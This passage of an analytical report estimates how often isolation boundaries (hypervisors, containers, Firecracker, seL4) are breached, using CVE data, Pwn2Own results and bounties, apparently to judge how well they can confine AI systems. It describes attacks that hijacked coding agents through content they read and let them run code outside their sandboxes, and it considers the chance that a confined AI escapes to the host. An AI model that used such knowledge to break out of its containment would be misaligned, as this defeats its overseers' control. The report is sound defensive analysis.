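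The Linux kernel's CVE team gives a number to any fix that might affect security, without judging how serious the flaw is. Jones argues that judging severity would be impossible because people configure the kernel in so many ways that a flaw nobody can reach on one machine may be easy to use on another. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* page, the team assigns numbers automatically only once a fix is available, and many of them are irrelevant to any one system. This policy is sensible for people who install every update anyway, but it makes a kernel record weak evidence that a program could have crossed the boundary.

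The new rule also added records for earlier years. Kroah-Hartman's totals, which count each flaw under the year developers fixed it, include 732 records for 2021 and 2,041 for 2022. The team issued all of these in 2024 or later, so a copy of the catalogue downloaded in 2023 would contain none of them. Comparisons between years should therefore state when the data was downloaded.

It is also unsafe to compare products by their number of records, because developers follow different rules for what counts as a vulnerability. Linux had 2,308 new records in the first half of 2026, ahead of Google with 1,752 and Microsoft with 843, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That’s a Good Thing* (2026). Kroah-Hartman thinks Linux leads because its developers report flaws responsibly. This is plausible, because Microsoft defines vulnerabilities more narrowly. These totals therefore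 can't show whether Linux is as secure as Windows.

AI tools then raised the numbers again. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer quoted by Willison (2026), said that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That rose to perhaps ten a week during 2025, but the additional reports were worthless AI-generated text. By early 2026 the list was receiving five to ten reports a day, and most were correct. Different people had also begun to report the same flaws. These duplicates had never occurred before but now arrived daily, so the number of reports overstates the number of separate flaws.

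The number of CVE records rose after the number of reports did. From version 6.9 to version 6.19, each kernel release had about 500 CVE records, according to TechSpot (2026). Version 7.0 had at least 1,000, and version 7.2 had between 1,500 and 2,000. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* points out that people are finding more flaws, but that the kernel does not necessarily contain more. Some of these flaws may be many years old.

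The kernel may have become safer during this rise. TechSpot reports that most of the records concern minor flaws, obsolete drivers or rarely used features, and that maintainers responded by deleting a batch of old drivers and an entire outdated networking subsystem. Tarreau thought that too many findings were being treated as security problems. In May 2026 he proposed new guidance for the kernel's documentation (Tarreau 2026, in *Documentation*) because most of the reports from automated tools described ordinary bugs.

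### The surge of 2026

Records for other software grew too. The CVE catalogue gained 48,150 records in 2025, according to CVE.ICU, a site that tracks it. The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reports that the NVD had almost matched that total by July 27, 2026, with 45,207 flaws. By the end of August, the number of published records had reached 57,883, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks.

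The pace then increased again. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck counted 100,222 records on November 13, and CVE.ICU counted 97,664 the next morning. On CVE.ICU's figures, organizations had published nearly 40,000 records in about ten weeks, more than four-fifths of the total for 2025. Forecasters did not expect this. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports one forecast of 66,000 records for the whole year. Greig reports that by late September experts were projecting 96,000. The total passed that with more than six weeks of the year left.

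The increase also shows up at individual companies. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July 2026 update, up from 309 in July 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the overall increase to people searching for flaws with AI, and *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) also reports this. But APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists other causes, including organizations working through old backlogs, more advisories from projects on GitHub, and the growth of software. Zero Day Clock adds that more organizations can now issue CVE numbers.

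The number of published records also depends on how quickly people can process them. AI tools find flaws faster than people can check and fix them, and Help Net Security notes that a dip in published records often means that the people who process them were on vacation or ill. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to search widely used software for flaws, is an extreme case. Garrity counted more than 23,000 reported findings from the project by the middle of 2026, but only 126 published CVE records. By November 9, VulnCheck attributed 442 records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. The catalogue may therefore list far fewer flaws in a product than people already know about.

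These totals would have doubled in 2026 even if every flaw had been in the software since 2015 and only the defenders had started looking harder, so they don't show that the risk of a breach doubled. The risk may have risen somewhat, since attackers can also use AI to search for flaws. A yearly rate that combines 2026 with earlier years averages over two very different levels of searching, so it is safer to compute the rate for 2026 separately.

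### The share of flaws that attackers use

The share of recorded flaws that were exploited held steady during 2026, while the number of records rose sharply. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, the figure behind Garrity's 1.4%. The share was still about 1.4% in mid-November, when VulnCheck's list had 1,363 entries for the year.

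The number of flaws is growing fast and the share that attackers use is steady, so attackers are using more flaws. If VulnCheck counted the same way both times, its list grew by about 83 flaws a month until June and by nearly 200 a month after that. Google's figures also show a rise. Greig reports that attackers used 141 of the flaws disclosed between January and August 2026, compared with 127 for all of 2025. That is about 18 a month, up from 11, a larger difference than chance would normally produce.

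Google's researchers attribute this rise to attackers exploiting published flaws faster, rather than to a large increase in new zero-days. Attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch. Cornelißen reports a similar change in VulnCheck's data, where the median time from publication to first attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Slow patching has therefore become riskier for anyone who depends on a hypervisor, even if new escapes are no more common.

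The 1.4% figure also only approximates the chance that attackers will use a given flaw, because it counts old flaws that attackers have just started to use but divides by the number of new flaws alone. In 2025, the 884 flaws on VulnCheck's list equaled about 1.8% of that year's records, but by the end of the year attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws published in 2025. That 1% will rise as attackers use more of them, and attackers have had even less time to use most flaws from the autumn of 2026.

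Attackers have so far used a similar share of the flaws found with AI. Garrity found that they had used 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%. With only 14 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%, so the true rate for AI-found flaws could be anywhere from half the rate for other flaws to considerably above it.

The general share is not a reliable estimate for a single boundary. Applying 1.4% to the kernel's 2,308 records for the first half of 2026 gives about 32, but the number of kernel flaws that attackers used may be different. The kernel team records many fixes that matter little, which should push the kernel's share down, but a kernel flaw that does work is valuable because so many systems share the same code. Looking up the kernel's own records in the lists of exploited flaws would give its share directly.

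### Attempts and unnoticed breaches

A rate from a database is an estimate of how often people find and disclose flaws. This has a direct use, because it tells an operator how often a boundary will have a publicly known hole. Suppose a hypervisor's maker discloses six escape flaws a year and an operator takes 14 days to install each patch. If the disclosures come at random times, the share of the year during which the operator's hosts have at least one known escape flaw is

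1 − e^(−6 × 14 / 365) = 21%

or about 75 days. Patching within two days would cut this to about 12 days. The calculation leaves out the time before disclosure, when the flaws were already there and somebody may have known about them.

The databases contain almost nothing about the number of attempts, because attackers do not report their failures and researchers who spend months on a hypervisor and find nothing rarely publish that. The five browser sandbox escapes of 2025 might have come from ten serious attempts or from five hundred, which would imply very different risks from an AI system that kept trying.

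These counts also miss attacks that nobody noticed. Charrier and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall in browser zero-days: browsers have become harder to attack, and attackers have become better at hiding. Their data don't show how much each contributed. They also think their figure of 14 zero-days in routers, firewalls and similar devices is too low, because most of these devices cannot run intrusion-detection software. Attacks on hypervisor hosts may also go undetected where owners run security software only inside the guests.

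Google's totals for past years can still change, since researchers keep discovering old attacks. Its 2025 data includes only patched flaws, so it omits any that attackers were still using in secret at the end of the year. A list of exploited flaws therefore gives a minimum for the number that attackers used. Even if it shows none for a particular hypervisor, attackers may have breached that hypervisor years ago without anyone noticing.

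## Counting from hacking contests and standing rewards

Vulnerability databases record almost no failed attempts. Hacking contests record some, because the organizer announces who will attack which product and then publishes the results. Standing rewards, which pay anyone who breaches a boundary while the offer is open, show how long a boundary lasts once breaching it earns a known sum.

### How Pwn2Own works

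The security firm Trend Micro runs the Pwn2Own contest through its Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to software makers. Contestants build their exploits beforehand and demonstrate them live against fully patched products. According to Trend Micro, the software makers know which products are targets but not which flaws the contestants will use. After the contest, software makers have 90 days to release patches before the Zero Day Initiative publishes the details.

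The Zero Day Initiative's rules for the May 2026 contest in Berlin give a contestant three attempts of up to ten minutes each, all within half an hour. In the virtualization category, a program that starts inside the guest must run code of the contestant's choice on the host or in the hypervisor. The container category has a similar requirement. Reading the host's memory is not enough to win, although an operator would call it a breach. The rules also exclude some optional components, such as 3D graphics acceleration, so a hypervisor may be easier to breach in a deployment that uses them.

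When several teams pick the same target, the organizer draws lots for the order. The first team to succeed wins the full prize, and later teams win less. For example, five entries took control of the Windows 11 kernel in 2026 and earned $30,000, $15,000, $15,000, $7,500 and $7,500.

The published results use four labels:

- Success: the exploit worked, and its flaws were new to the organizer and the software maker.
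- Failure: the team could not get its exploit working in the time allowed.
- Collision: the exploit worked, but it relied on a flaw that the maker already knew about or that an earlier contestant had used.
- Withdrawal: the team pulled out before its attempt.

Some entries get a mixed "success/collision" label because only some of their flaws were new. A count of breaches should include collisions, since the exploit still got through a fully patched product, but a count of new flaws should leave out the ones already known.

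*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists 49 scheduled entries. The daily results show 26 successes, 3 mixed results, 7 collisions, 8 failures and 5 withdrawals. SecurityWeek also counted eight failures. Counting successes, mixed results and collisions, exploits worked in 36 of the 44 attempts that took place, or 82%. If withdrawals count as failures, the share falls to 73%.

The daily results are a more reliable source than later summaries. Trend Micro's article about the contest lists Oracle's AI database among the products contestants breached, but Childs recorded the only entry against it as a failure.

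### Entries that had to reach the host

The contest introduced virtual machine escapes in 2016. The table below covers five of the contests since then. The results come from *Pwn2Own 2017* (Gorenc, 2017), VMware (2022), *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2024* (Childs, 2024), *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) and the 2026 pages. The 2024 rows cover only the second day and the 2025 rows only the first and third days, so the counts for both years are minimums.

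| Year | Target | Outcome | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Virtual machines | 2 successes | Not listed separately |
| 2017 | Hyper-V | No attempt | None paid |
| 2022 | ESXi and VMware Workstation | No entries | $150,000 and $75,000 offered |
| 2024 | VMware Workstation | 1 success, partly with a known flaw | $30,000 |
| 2024 | Oracle VirtualBox | 1 success | $20,000 |
| 2024 | Docker Desktop | 1 success | $60,000 |
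| 2025 | Oracle VirtualBox | 1 success | $40,000 |
| 2025 | Docker Desktop | 1 success | $60,000 |
| 2025 | ESXi | 1 success/collision | $112,500 |
| 2025 | VMware Workstation | 1 success | $80,000 |
| 2025 | Virtual machine (product not named) and Windows | 1 success | $70,000 |
| 2025 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | 1 success | $30,000 |
| 2026 | ESXi | 1 success, 1 failure | $200,000 |
| 2026 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | 2 successes, 1 failure | $50,000 and $25,000 |
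| 2026 | Hyper-V, KVM, Firecracker, containerd, Docker Engine | No entries | $50,000 to $250,000 offered |

The ESXi entry in the 2025 rows used two flaws, one of which matched a flaw in an earlier entry, so it was not the only ESXi entry that year.

Contestants breached only one hypervisor in 2026, mainly because the list of targets changed, so the table doesn't show that hypervisors became much safer. In 2025 the Zero Day Initiative offered prizes for VirtualBox, VMware Workstation, ESXi and Hyper-V. In 2026 it dropped VirtualBox and Workstation, both of which contestants had breached in 2024 and 2025. The 2026 list included KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel, but nobody entered against it.

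The 2026 ESXi win also shows how long a flaw used in a contest can stay unpatched. The contestant demonstrated it on May 16, and VMware (2026) announced the fix on July 29. For those 74 days, every ESXi customer with the flaw, including those who installed every patch on the day it came out, depended on the contestant, the organizer and VMware keeping it secret.

### Three successes in five attempts

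In 2026, five entries had to cross from a guest or a container to the host, and three of them (60%) succeeded. The successes were one of the two entries against ESXi and two of the three against NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to NVIDIA's graphics chips.

The 95% interval for a proportion follows the same idea as the Poisson interval. For three successes in five attempts, the lower end is the success probability p that solves

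10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025

This gives p = 0.147 for the lower end, and the upper end is 0.947. The data are compatible with any value in this range, so they don't show that boundaries are harder to beat than the contest's other targets, where exploits worked in 33 of 39 attempts (85%).

A team usually registers because it has an exploit that works in its own lab, and a team that spends six months on a hypervisor and finds nothing usually doesn't enter. The 60% therefore estimates how often a prepared exploit works on stage within half an hour. It is almost no help to an operator in estimating how likely anyone is to produce an exploit. More data would narrow the interval but wouldn't fix this problem.

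A failed attempt at a contest is also weak evidence that a boundary is secure. The failed ESXi entry was scheduled for 1:30 p.m. on the last day, and the successful entry against the same product was scheduled for 4 p.m. The team that failed may have needed only another hour, and a program that spends a year inside a virtual machine would not face the contest's half-hour limit.

### The share of contest years with a breach

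A more useful measure is the share of contest years in which somebody breached a given target. Researchers know roughly what the targets and prizes will be and have months to prepare. A year in which nobody brings a working exploit counts as a year without a breach, so this measure accounts for at least some of the people who tried and found nothing.

| Target | Contest years counted | Years with a breach |
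|---|---|---|
| ESXi | 2022, 2025, 2026 | 2025, 2026 |
| VMware Workstation | 2022, 2024, 2025 | 2024, 2025 |
| Oracle VirtualBox | 2024, 2025 | 2024, 2025 |
| Docker Desktop | 2024, 2025 | 2024, 2025 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | 2025, 2026 | 2025, 2026 |
| Hyper-V | 2017, 2026 | None |
| KVM | 2026 | None |
| Firecracker | 2026 | None |

These shares are rough. ESXi's share here is two of three, but *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) says no contestant had breached it before 2025. If the organizer offered it every year from 2022 to 2026, the share is two of five, with an interval of about 5% to 85%. Both breaches came in the last two contests, which an average doesn't show, so I expect the next contest to look more like 2025 and 2026 than like 2022.

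Contest results can also lag behind real attackers, who may have had an ESXi escape more than a year before the first contestant did. Contest years without an exploit show only that nobody chose to demonstrate one there.

The time between a product becoming a target and the first win against it varies a lot. The container category began in 2024, and a team escaped from Docker Desktop that same year. Gorenc recorded two virtual machine escapes in the second year that prizes were offered for them. ESXi was a target by 2022 at the latest, and the first win against it came in 2025.

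### Browsers, kernels and coding agents

Browser sandbox escapes should not count as host escapes, because a browser sandbox is a different kind of boundary. In 2026 one contestant escaped Microsoft Edge's sandbox and won $175,000. The exploit combined four flaws, which count as one breach. This was the only browser entry that year that had to leave the sandbox. The others were "renderer only" entries, in which contestants win by taking control of the restricted process that handles web pages. That process runs inside the sandbox, so controlling it does not breach the sandbox.

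The kernel results also matter for containers, which rely on the host's kernel. Ten entries in 2026 tried to take control of the Windows 11 or Red Hat Linux kernel from an ordinary user account, and nine succeeded, one of them partly by using a known flaw. The 95% interval for the success rate is about 55% to nearly 100%. Some of these exploits might not work from inside a container, because a container can block access to parts of the kernel that an ordinary user can reach.

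In 2026 the contest also added a category for coding agents. Contestants had to give the agent something they controlled, such as a web page or a code repository, and use it to run code outside the limits of the agent's sandbox and permissions. The agents ran with their default protections on.

| Product | Successes | Collisions | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cursor | 2 | 0 | 0 |
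| Anthropic's Claude products | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Ten of 11 entries worked, although five of those used flaws that were already known. On the second day, Childs recorded two wins against Cursor, one against Codex, and a collision (a successful attack using a known flaw) against Claude Desktop. The attacks came through outside material the agent was reading, and the rules excluded tricks that only changed what the model wrote. The results are evidence about the agents' built-in protections, and they support Anthropic's advice to put another boundary around the whole agent.

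### Prizes as a measure of difficulty

The organizer tends to offer more for targets that are harder to breach, so the prizes give a rough ranking. For 2026 the top awards were:

| Target | Prize |
|---|---|
| Red Hat Linux kernel | $20,000 |
| Windows 11 kernel | $30,000 |
| KVM | $50,000 |
| containerd or Docker Engine | $60,000 |
| Firecracker | $100,000 |
| ESXi | $150,000 |
| Hyper-V | $250,000 |

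The organizer offered $75,000 for taking control of the restricted process in Chrome or Edge and a total of $175,000 for also escaping the sandbox, so it valued the escape at about $100,000. For Safari the difference was only $50,000.

The ranking agrees with the results at both ends. Contestants breached the two targets with the lowest prizes nine times, and nobody entered against the one with the highest. But prizes also depend on who is paying. Amazon's cloud business co-sponsored the 2026 contest, which let the organizer raise the Firecracker award. The $50,000 prize for KVM can't be a good estimate of how hard KVM is to breach, because Google was offering five times as much for an escape from the same hypervisor.

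### Two years of rewards for a KVM escape

Google's offer is a standing reward called kvmCTF. Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) announced its launch on June 27, 2024. Participants book time on a dedicated machine that runs a single guest and try to attack the host from inside it. They prove success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of secret text, and only zero-days count. Unlike Pwn2Own, the program also pays for partial breaches:

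| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Full escape from the virtual machine | $250,000 |
| Writing to any chosen place in the host's memory | $100,000 |
| Reading any chosen place in the host's memory | $50,000 |
| More limited writing to memory | $50,000 |
| Crashing the host | $20,000 |
| More limited reading of memory | $10,000 |

These categories separate crashes from escapes. If Google also published how many sessions participants had booked, analysts could compute a rate per session.

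Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reported a payment for a full escape on July 8, 2026, a little over two years after the launch. It is unclear whether this was the first full award. If it was, the time to first success gives an estimate of the rate. The chance of at least one success within a time t is 1 − e^(−rate × t), as before. Setting this to 2.5% and then to 97.5%, with t = 2 years, gives the two ends of a 95% interval:

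lower limit = 0.0253 / 2 = 0.013 a year

upper limit = 3.69 / 2 = 1.84 a year

The best single estimate is one escape every two years (1 / 2). But the interval runs from one every 79 years to nearly two a year, so one success after two years narrows down the rate very little.

The age of the flaw is more informative. OODA Loop's *New Januscape Linux flaw allows VM escape on Intel AMD devices* reports that the flaw was about 16 years old when it was patched in June 2026. It was therefore present when the reward opened and remained for almost two years while $250,000 was on offer. A guest could already escape the hypervisor in May 2026, when an analyst checking the program would have seen no full award.

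Another KVM escape followed within months. Vercel is a cloud company whose customers use its sandboxes to run code written by AI agents. Between August 18 and September 1, 2026, it offered up to $50,000 per report, and $1 million in total, for breaches of those sandboxes. Each sandbox is a container inside a Firecracker virtual machine, with a network filter outside it (Vercel, 2026). Vercel treats the virtual machine and the filter as the security boundary. It would pay for a way past either one, but not for an escape from the container that only reached the virtual machine's operating system.

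Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that Vercel's chief executive confirmed the finding on October 3, and cites a report that the researcher received $50,000. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), the flaw let a guest read the host's memory in Vercel's live sandboxes. The researcher ran code on the host only in lab tests. The live result would not have won a prize at Pwn2Own. The flaw was in KVM, which Firecracker depends on, so it is weak evidence about the quality of Firecracker's own code.

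Counting both escapes gives two in about 2.3 years, or 0.9 a year, with an interval of 0.1 to 3.2. Vercel's two weeks alone would give a misleading rate of 26 a year (one success in 14 days), because the researcher may have done much of the work before the offer opened. A short, well-advertised prize collects exploits that people already have or nearly have, so the two weeks measure how fast people submit them.

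### Rewards for Linux kernel exploits

Google also pays for exploits against the Linux kernel. It reported in 2023 that its program, kCTF, had paid $1.8 million for 42 exploits, an average of about $43,000 each. One kernel component accounted for 60% of the past year's submissions, so operators who didn't need that component could avoid many of the known exploits by switching it off.

Not all participants were established experts. When Google (2022) promoted the program, it recommended a free university workshop to people who didn't know where to start. The rate at which exploits arrived therefore depended partly on how many people Google could attract and train.

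Counting submissions to kernelCTF, the program's successor, can overstate or understate the number of flaws. Under Google's rules, the same flaw can win once on each of several kernel versions, so one flaw can produce several successful submissions. The rules also treat several flaws as one if a single patch fixes them all, which lowers the count. Anyone using these records should group them by flaw first, as with CVE records.

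The 2023 figures are old, and AI has since changed the cost of finding kernel flaws. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that in one run an automated system found, confirmed and wrote patches for 948 Linux flaws that let an ordinary user gain full control. The computing cost $1.2 million at OpenAI's list prices, or about $1,300 per flaw. That is about 1/16 of the top Pwn2Own prize for the Linux kernel and 1/34 of the average kCTF payment.

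These prices are not quite comparable. A prize has to cover a researcher's time and the risk of finding nothing, while OpenAI's figure leaves out the cost of building the system. kCTF also paid for finished exploits, which take more work than a confirmed flaw. Still, if the kernel had at least 948 such flaws at once, there is little point in estimating the chance that one exists. It is more useful to estimate how much money and time it takes to find and use one, which appears to be falling quickly.

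### What an unclaimed prize means

Several large prizes had no takers in May 2026. The sequence of offers for KVM and Firecracker shows how little that meant:

| Offer | Period | Top prize | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pwn2Own, Hyper-V | May 2026 | $250,000 | No entry |
| Pwn2Own, Firecracker | May 2026 | $100,000 | No entry |
| Pwn2Own, KVM | May 2026 | $50,000 | No entry |
| kvmCTF, KVM | From June 2024 | $250,000 | Payment reported in July 2026 |
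| Vercel, Firecracker sandbox | August to September 2026 | $50,000 | KVM zero-day confirmed in October 2026 |

News of Google's payment came less than two months after the contest ended. Hyunwoo Kim, who found the KVM flaw, appears to be the researcher of the same name who won $5,000 in Berlin for an exploit against the Red Hat Linux kernel. The patch for the KVM flaw came out in June, so Kim may well have known about it during the contest. Entering it there would have made no financial sense, because the prize was a fifth of Google's. Pwn2Own also passes every flaw to the software maker, so Kim could hardly have sold it to Google afterwards as a zero-day.

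A prize can also go unclaimed for other reasons. Software makers sometimes fix the necessary flaw just before the contest. Microsoft and VMware released large sets of patches shortly before the 2017 contest, and Gorenc reports that several teams pulled out immediately afterward. Some teams had reported flaws to the makers, hoping to break their competitors' exploits. In 2022, VMware noted some interest in its products, but nobody had an entry scheduled by the deadline.

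Cost also matters. Suppose two researchers would have to spend six months looking for a hypervisor escape, at $20,000 per person per month, and think they have an even chance of finding one. The attempt would cost $240,000. With a $250,000 prize, the expected return is $125,000, so a team that cares only about money won't start. The return could be even lower, because an unlucky draw or a collision would reduce the prize. An attacker who expects to make millions from the same escape could still decide to try, as could an AI system whose working time costs very little.

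A short calculation shows how much an unclaimed prize should change an analyst's mind. Let h be the probability, before the contest, that somebody has a working exploit, and let e be the probability that this person would enter it. If nobody enters, the probability that an exploit exists becomes

h(1 − e) / (1 − he)

If h starts at 50% and anyone with an exploit would very probably enter (e = 80%), the lack of an entry lowers the probability that someone has an exploit to 17%. If they would probably take it elsewhere (e = 10%), the probability only falls to 47%. For KVM in May 2026, e must have been low, because a better offer was open to everyone.

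For Hyper-V, e may have been higher, since $250,000 was the largest prize in the category. The lack of an entry is therefore somewhat better evidence for Hyper-V than for KVM. The evidence is still weak, because there was no entry in 2017 either, and the results don't show whether anyone spent serious time on Hyper-V in either year.

### Changes to the contest in 2026

Trend Micro reports that the 2026 contest reached maximum capacity for the first time and that the organizer had to close entries before the planned deadline. This makes it hard to infer a trend by comparing it with earlier contests. It also adds another possible reason for an unclaimed prize, since a team with a late Hyper-V exploit could have found the schedule full. The number of slots also capped the number of successes, however many teams had working exploits.

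Most of the contestants also used AI agents to choose where to look, find flaws and develop the exploits. Trend Micro says that only a few teams worked entirely without AI, a change from two years earlier. The company sells protection against such attacks and did not run a survey, but it based this on direct conversations with the teams. If AI saves a team several months of work, teams now do much more searching in one contest year than they did in 2022.

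The contest's totals are consistent with this but don't prove it:

| Contest | New flaws | Total awards | Average per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 51 | $833,000 | $16,000 |
| 2024 (Vancouver) | 29 | $1,132,500 | $39,000 |
| 2025 (Berlin) | 28 | $1,078,750 | $39,000 |
| 2026 (Berlin) | 47 | $1,298,250 | $28,000 |

The number of flaws rose by two-thirds between 2025 and 2026, and the average payment fell by more than a quarter. AI may have made flaws easier to find. But the organizer also added many AI products with prizes of $20,000 to $40,000, which would lower the average by itself, and the 2017 contest had more flaws than any other. Childs's final results for 2026 include only one new hypervisor escape, so most of the increase came from software other than hypervisors.

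Later contests may differ again. For the next Pwn2Own, in Cork in October 2026, the Zero Day Initiative required contestants to have earned at least $15,000 from its program, with up to ten exceptions. It also limited each contestant to five entries and planned to close registration once it had 80. The contest had no hypervisor or container category. It kept Claude Code and Codex as targets but accepted a narrower range of attacks, so a lower success rate there would not show that the agents had become safer.

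As with CVE records, an analyst should compute the rate for 2026 separately and note the prize, target list and entry limits beside each year's count. The uncertainty is large because the new series has only one year. Given the KVM record, an analyst would be unwise to assume that a boundary will last a year just because nobody claimed the last prize.

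## Boundaries with small or unusual records

Nobody signed up to attack Firecracker at Pwn2Own in May 2026, and the CVE catalogue lists only a few flaws in Firecracker's own code. Breach rates are also hard to estimate from the records of verified kernels, hardware enclaves and air gaps. A low count is a reason to rely on a boundary only if the count is low because the boundary is strong. It could also be low because few capable people have tried to breach the boundary, or because those who succeeded kept quiet.

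### Minimal virtual machines

Firecracker is small because it offers its guests very little. The project's website lists only five emulated devices. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products for running AI-written code and found that the Firecracker process can make only 55 kinds of request to the host's kernel. The container product in the comparison allowed all of the more than 400 kinds. A guest can't exploit a flaw in kernel code it can't reach, so this restriction should lower the breach rate. But as the paper points out, the code that remains reachable is just as likely to contain flaws.

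Firecracker had five CVE records in the 8.6 years to May 2026, three of them from before 2021. In *CVE-2020-16843*, Iorga (2020) reported that heavy traffic could freeze a guest's own network connection, which disrupts the guest but is not a breach. Alexandra (2020) announced the Firecracker maintainers' fix for a flaw that could overload the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov class the third early flaw as a potential escape.

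The other two came in 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), a January bulletin from Amazon's cloud business, describes a flaw in the "jailer", a companion program that serves as a second line of defense if someone escapes the virtual machine. The flaw could let a user overwrite files on the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov count it as an escape, but AWS's workaround is to restrict which host users can access the jailer's folder, so a program confined to a guest probably could not have escaped using this flaw alone. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) followed in April. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-5747 Detail*, a guest's administrator might have been able to run code on the host, but only under extra conditions, such as a custom guest kernel.

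The rate depends heavily on which of these an analyst counts:

| What counts as an event | Count | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any CVE record for Firecracker | 5 | 0.58 | 0.19 to 1.36 |
| Actual or potential escapes, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov class them | 3 | 0.35 | 0.07 to 1.02 |
| The same, without the jailer flaw | 2 | 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.84 |
| Full escapes shown through Firecracker's own code | 0 | 0 | Up to 0.35, by the rule of three |

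Comparing Firecracker with other isolation software gives some idea of how much its small size helps. These figures from Andronchik and Lokhmakov cover the 24 months to May 2026. Libkrun, like Firecracker, is a minimal virtual machine program.

| Software | Lines of code | Age in years | CVE records | Of those, escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc | 310,000 | 10.9 | 4 | 4 |
| Firecracker | 85,000 | 8.6 | 2 | 2 |
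| libkrun | 72,000 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |

Firecracker had 2.4 records per 100,000 lines and runc had 1.3, though with counts this small the difference could easily be chance. Firecracker's code is therefore not obviously cleaner line for line, and any advantage comes from having less of it.

Libkrun's zero is the least informative figure in the table. Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave libkrun out of their ranking because no academics have studied it and its developers don't run a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. They think the most likely explanation is that nobody has looked.

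Firecracker has had far more use. It runs AWS Lambda, a service that executes customers' code on demand, more than 15 trillion times a month according to Firecracker's website. If no code escaped during one such month, the rule of three would give an upper limit of one escape per 5 trillion runs. That limit is useless for estimating how often a hostile program would escape, because nearly all of these runs are ordinary customer code that was not written to escape.

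### The host kernel under Firecracker

Firecracker's own CVE records contained no sign of the breach in Vercel's challenge. Firerun had reported the flaw as a KVM zero-day, but The Hacker News reports that it was in the networking code of the host's Linux kernel. If that is right, the rate of 0.9 escapes a year derived from Google's and Vercel's rewards applies to the host kernel as a whole, and only one of the two escapes was through KVM itself.

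The researcher, Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai, found no misconfiguration, and the firm described Vercel's sandboxes as more hardened than the industry norm. On test machines, the same flaw could also crash a host and stop every sandbox on it. In November, OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) and iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reported a demonstration that used the flaw to break out of Firecracker. According to OpenNET, the demonstration ran code with full rights on the host.

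In May, Andronchik and Lokhmakov wrote that a flaw in the host's kernel would lead to an escape from a minimal virtual machine only if the virtual machine software also had a flaw. The October flaw is a counterexample. This matters because the kernel had about 3,500 CVE records over 24 months, compared with 11 across all five isolation programs in their study. A Firecracker guest can't reach most of those kernel flaws, but nobody has published a count of the ones it can reach.

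An operator should therefore count escapes from the whole arrangement. For Firecracker on a Linux host, there has been at least one, even though there have been none through Firecracker's own code. The operator also depends on whoever packages the software. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the makers of isolation programs typically released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, while products built on those programs took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt a new version.

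### Verified software

The main evidence for the security of seL4, a minimal kernel, is a proof that its C code meets its specification, rather than a breach count. According to the seL4 project, this rules out classes of common programming errors, including some that have caused many breaches elsewhere. The seL4 proofs also cover isolation between programs, including the absence of information leaks. On some processors they extend to the compiled code, whereas the original verification paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct.

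A breach could still happen where the proofs stop. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the main places:

- About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and a similar amount on others.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. This is roughly 14% of its 8,700 lines of C.
- The hardware, which has to work as the mathematical model says.
- Devices that can write directly to memory. These must be absent or well behaved, so their drivers need verification too.
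- Leaks through timing. The proof that secrets stay secret covers what the kernel stores, but not what a program can infer from how long things take.

The hardware assumption has already failed once. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory. It affected seL4 on those processors because they did not behave as seL4's proof assumed, though the proof was still valid. The seL4 developers released a workaround that spring.

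Users can also lose the protection without noticing. Not every property holds on every processor or in every configuration. June Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that downloading seL4 is not enough to get a verified kernel, and that running one does not mean the whole system keeps its parts separate. Someone still has to design the system correctly and verify its other critical parts. If the shop developer ran an agent on seL4 and gave it a route to the live database, the kernel would allow the connection.

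There has been little public testing of seL4 by attackers. The best-known trial was part of a US military research program. Quanta Magazine reported in 2016 that a team of hackers had spent six weeks inside one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer, which ran on seL4, and could not get into the rest. They started from a position close to that of an AI system confined to a guest. But a single failed attempt is almost worthless as statistical evidence, because the 95% upper limit on the chance of success is still 95%. The proof is a much better reason than the trial to trust seL4.

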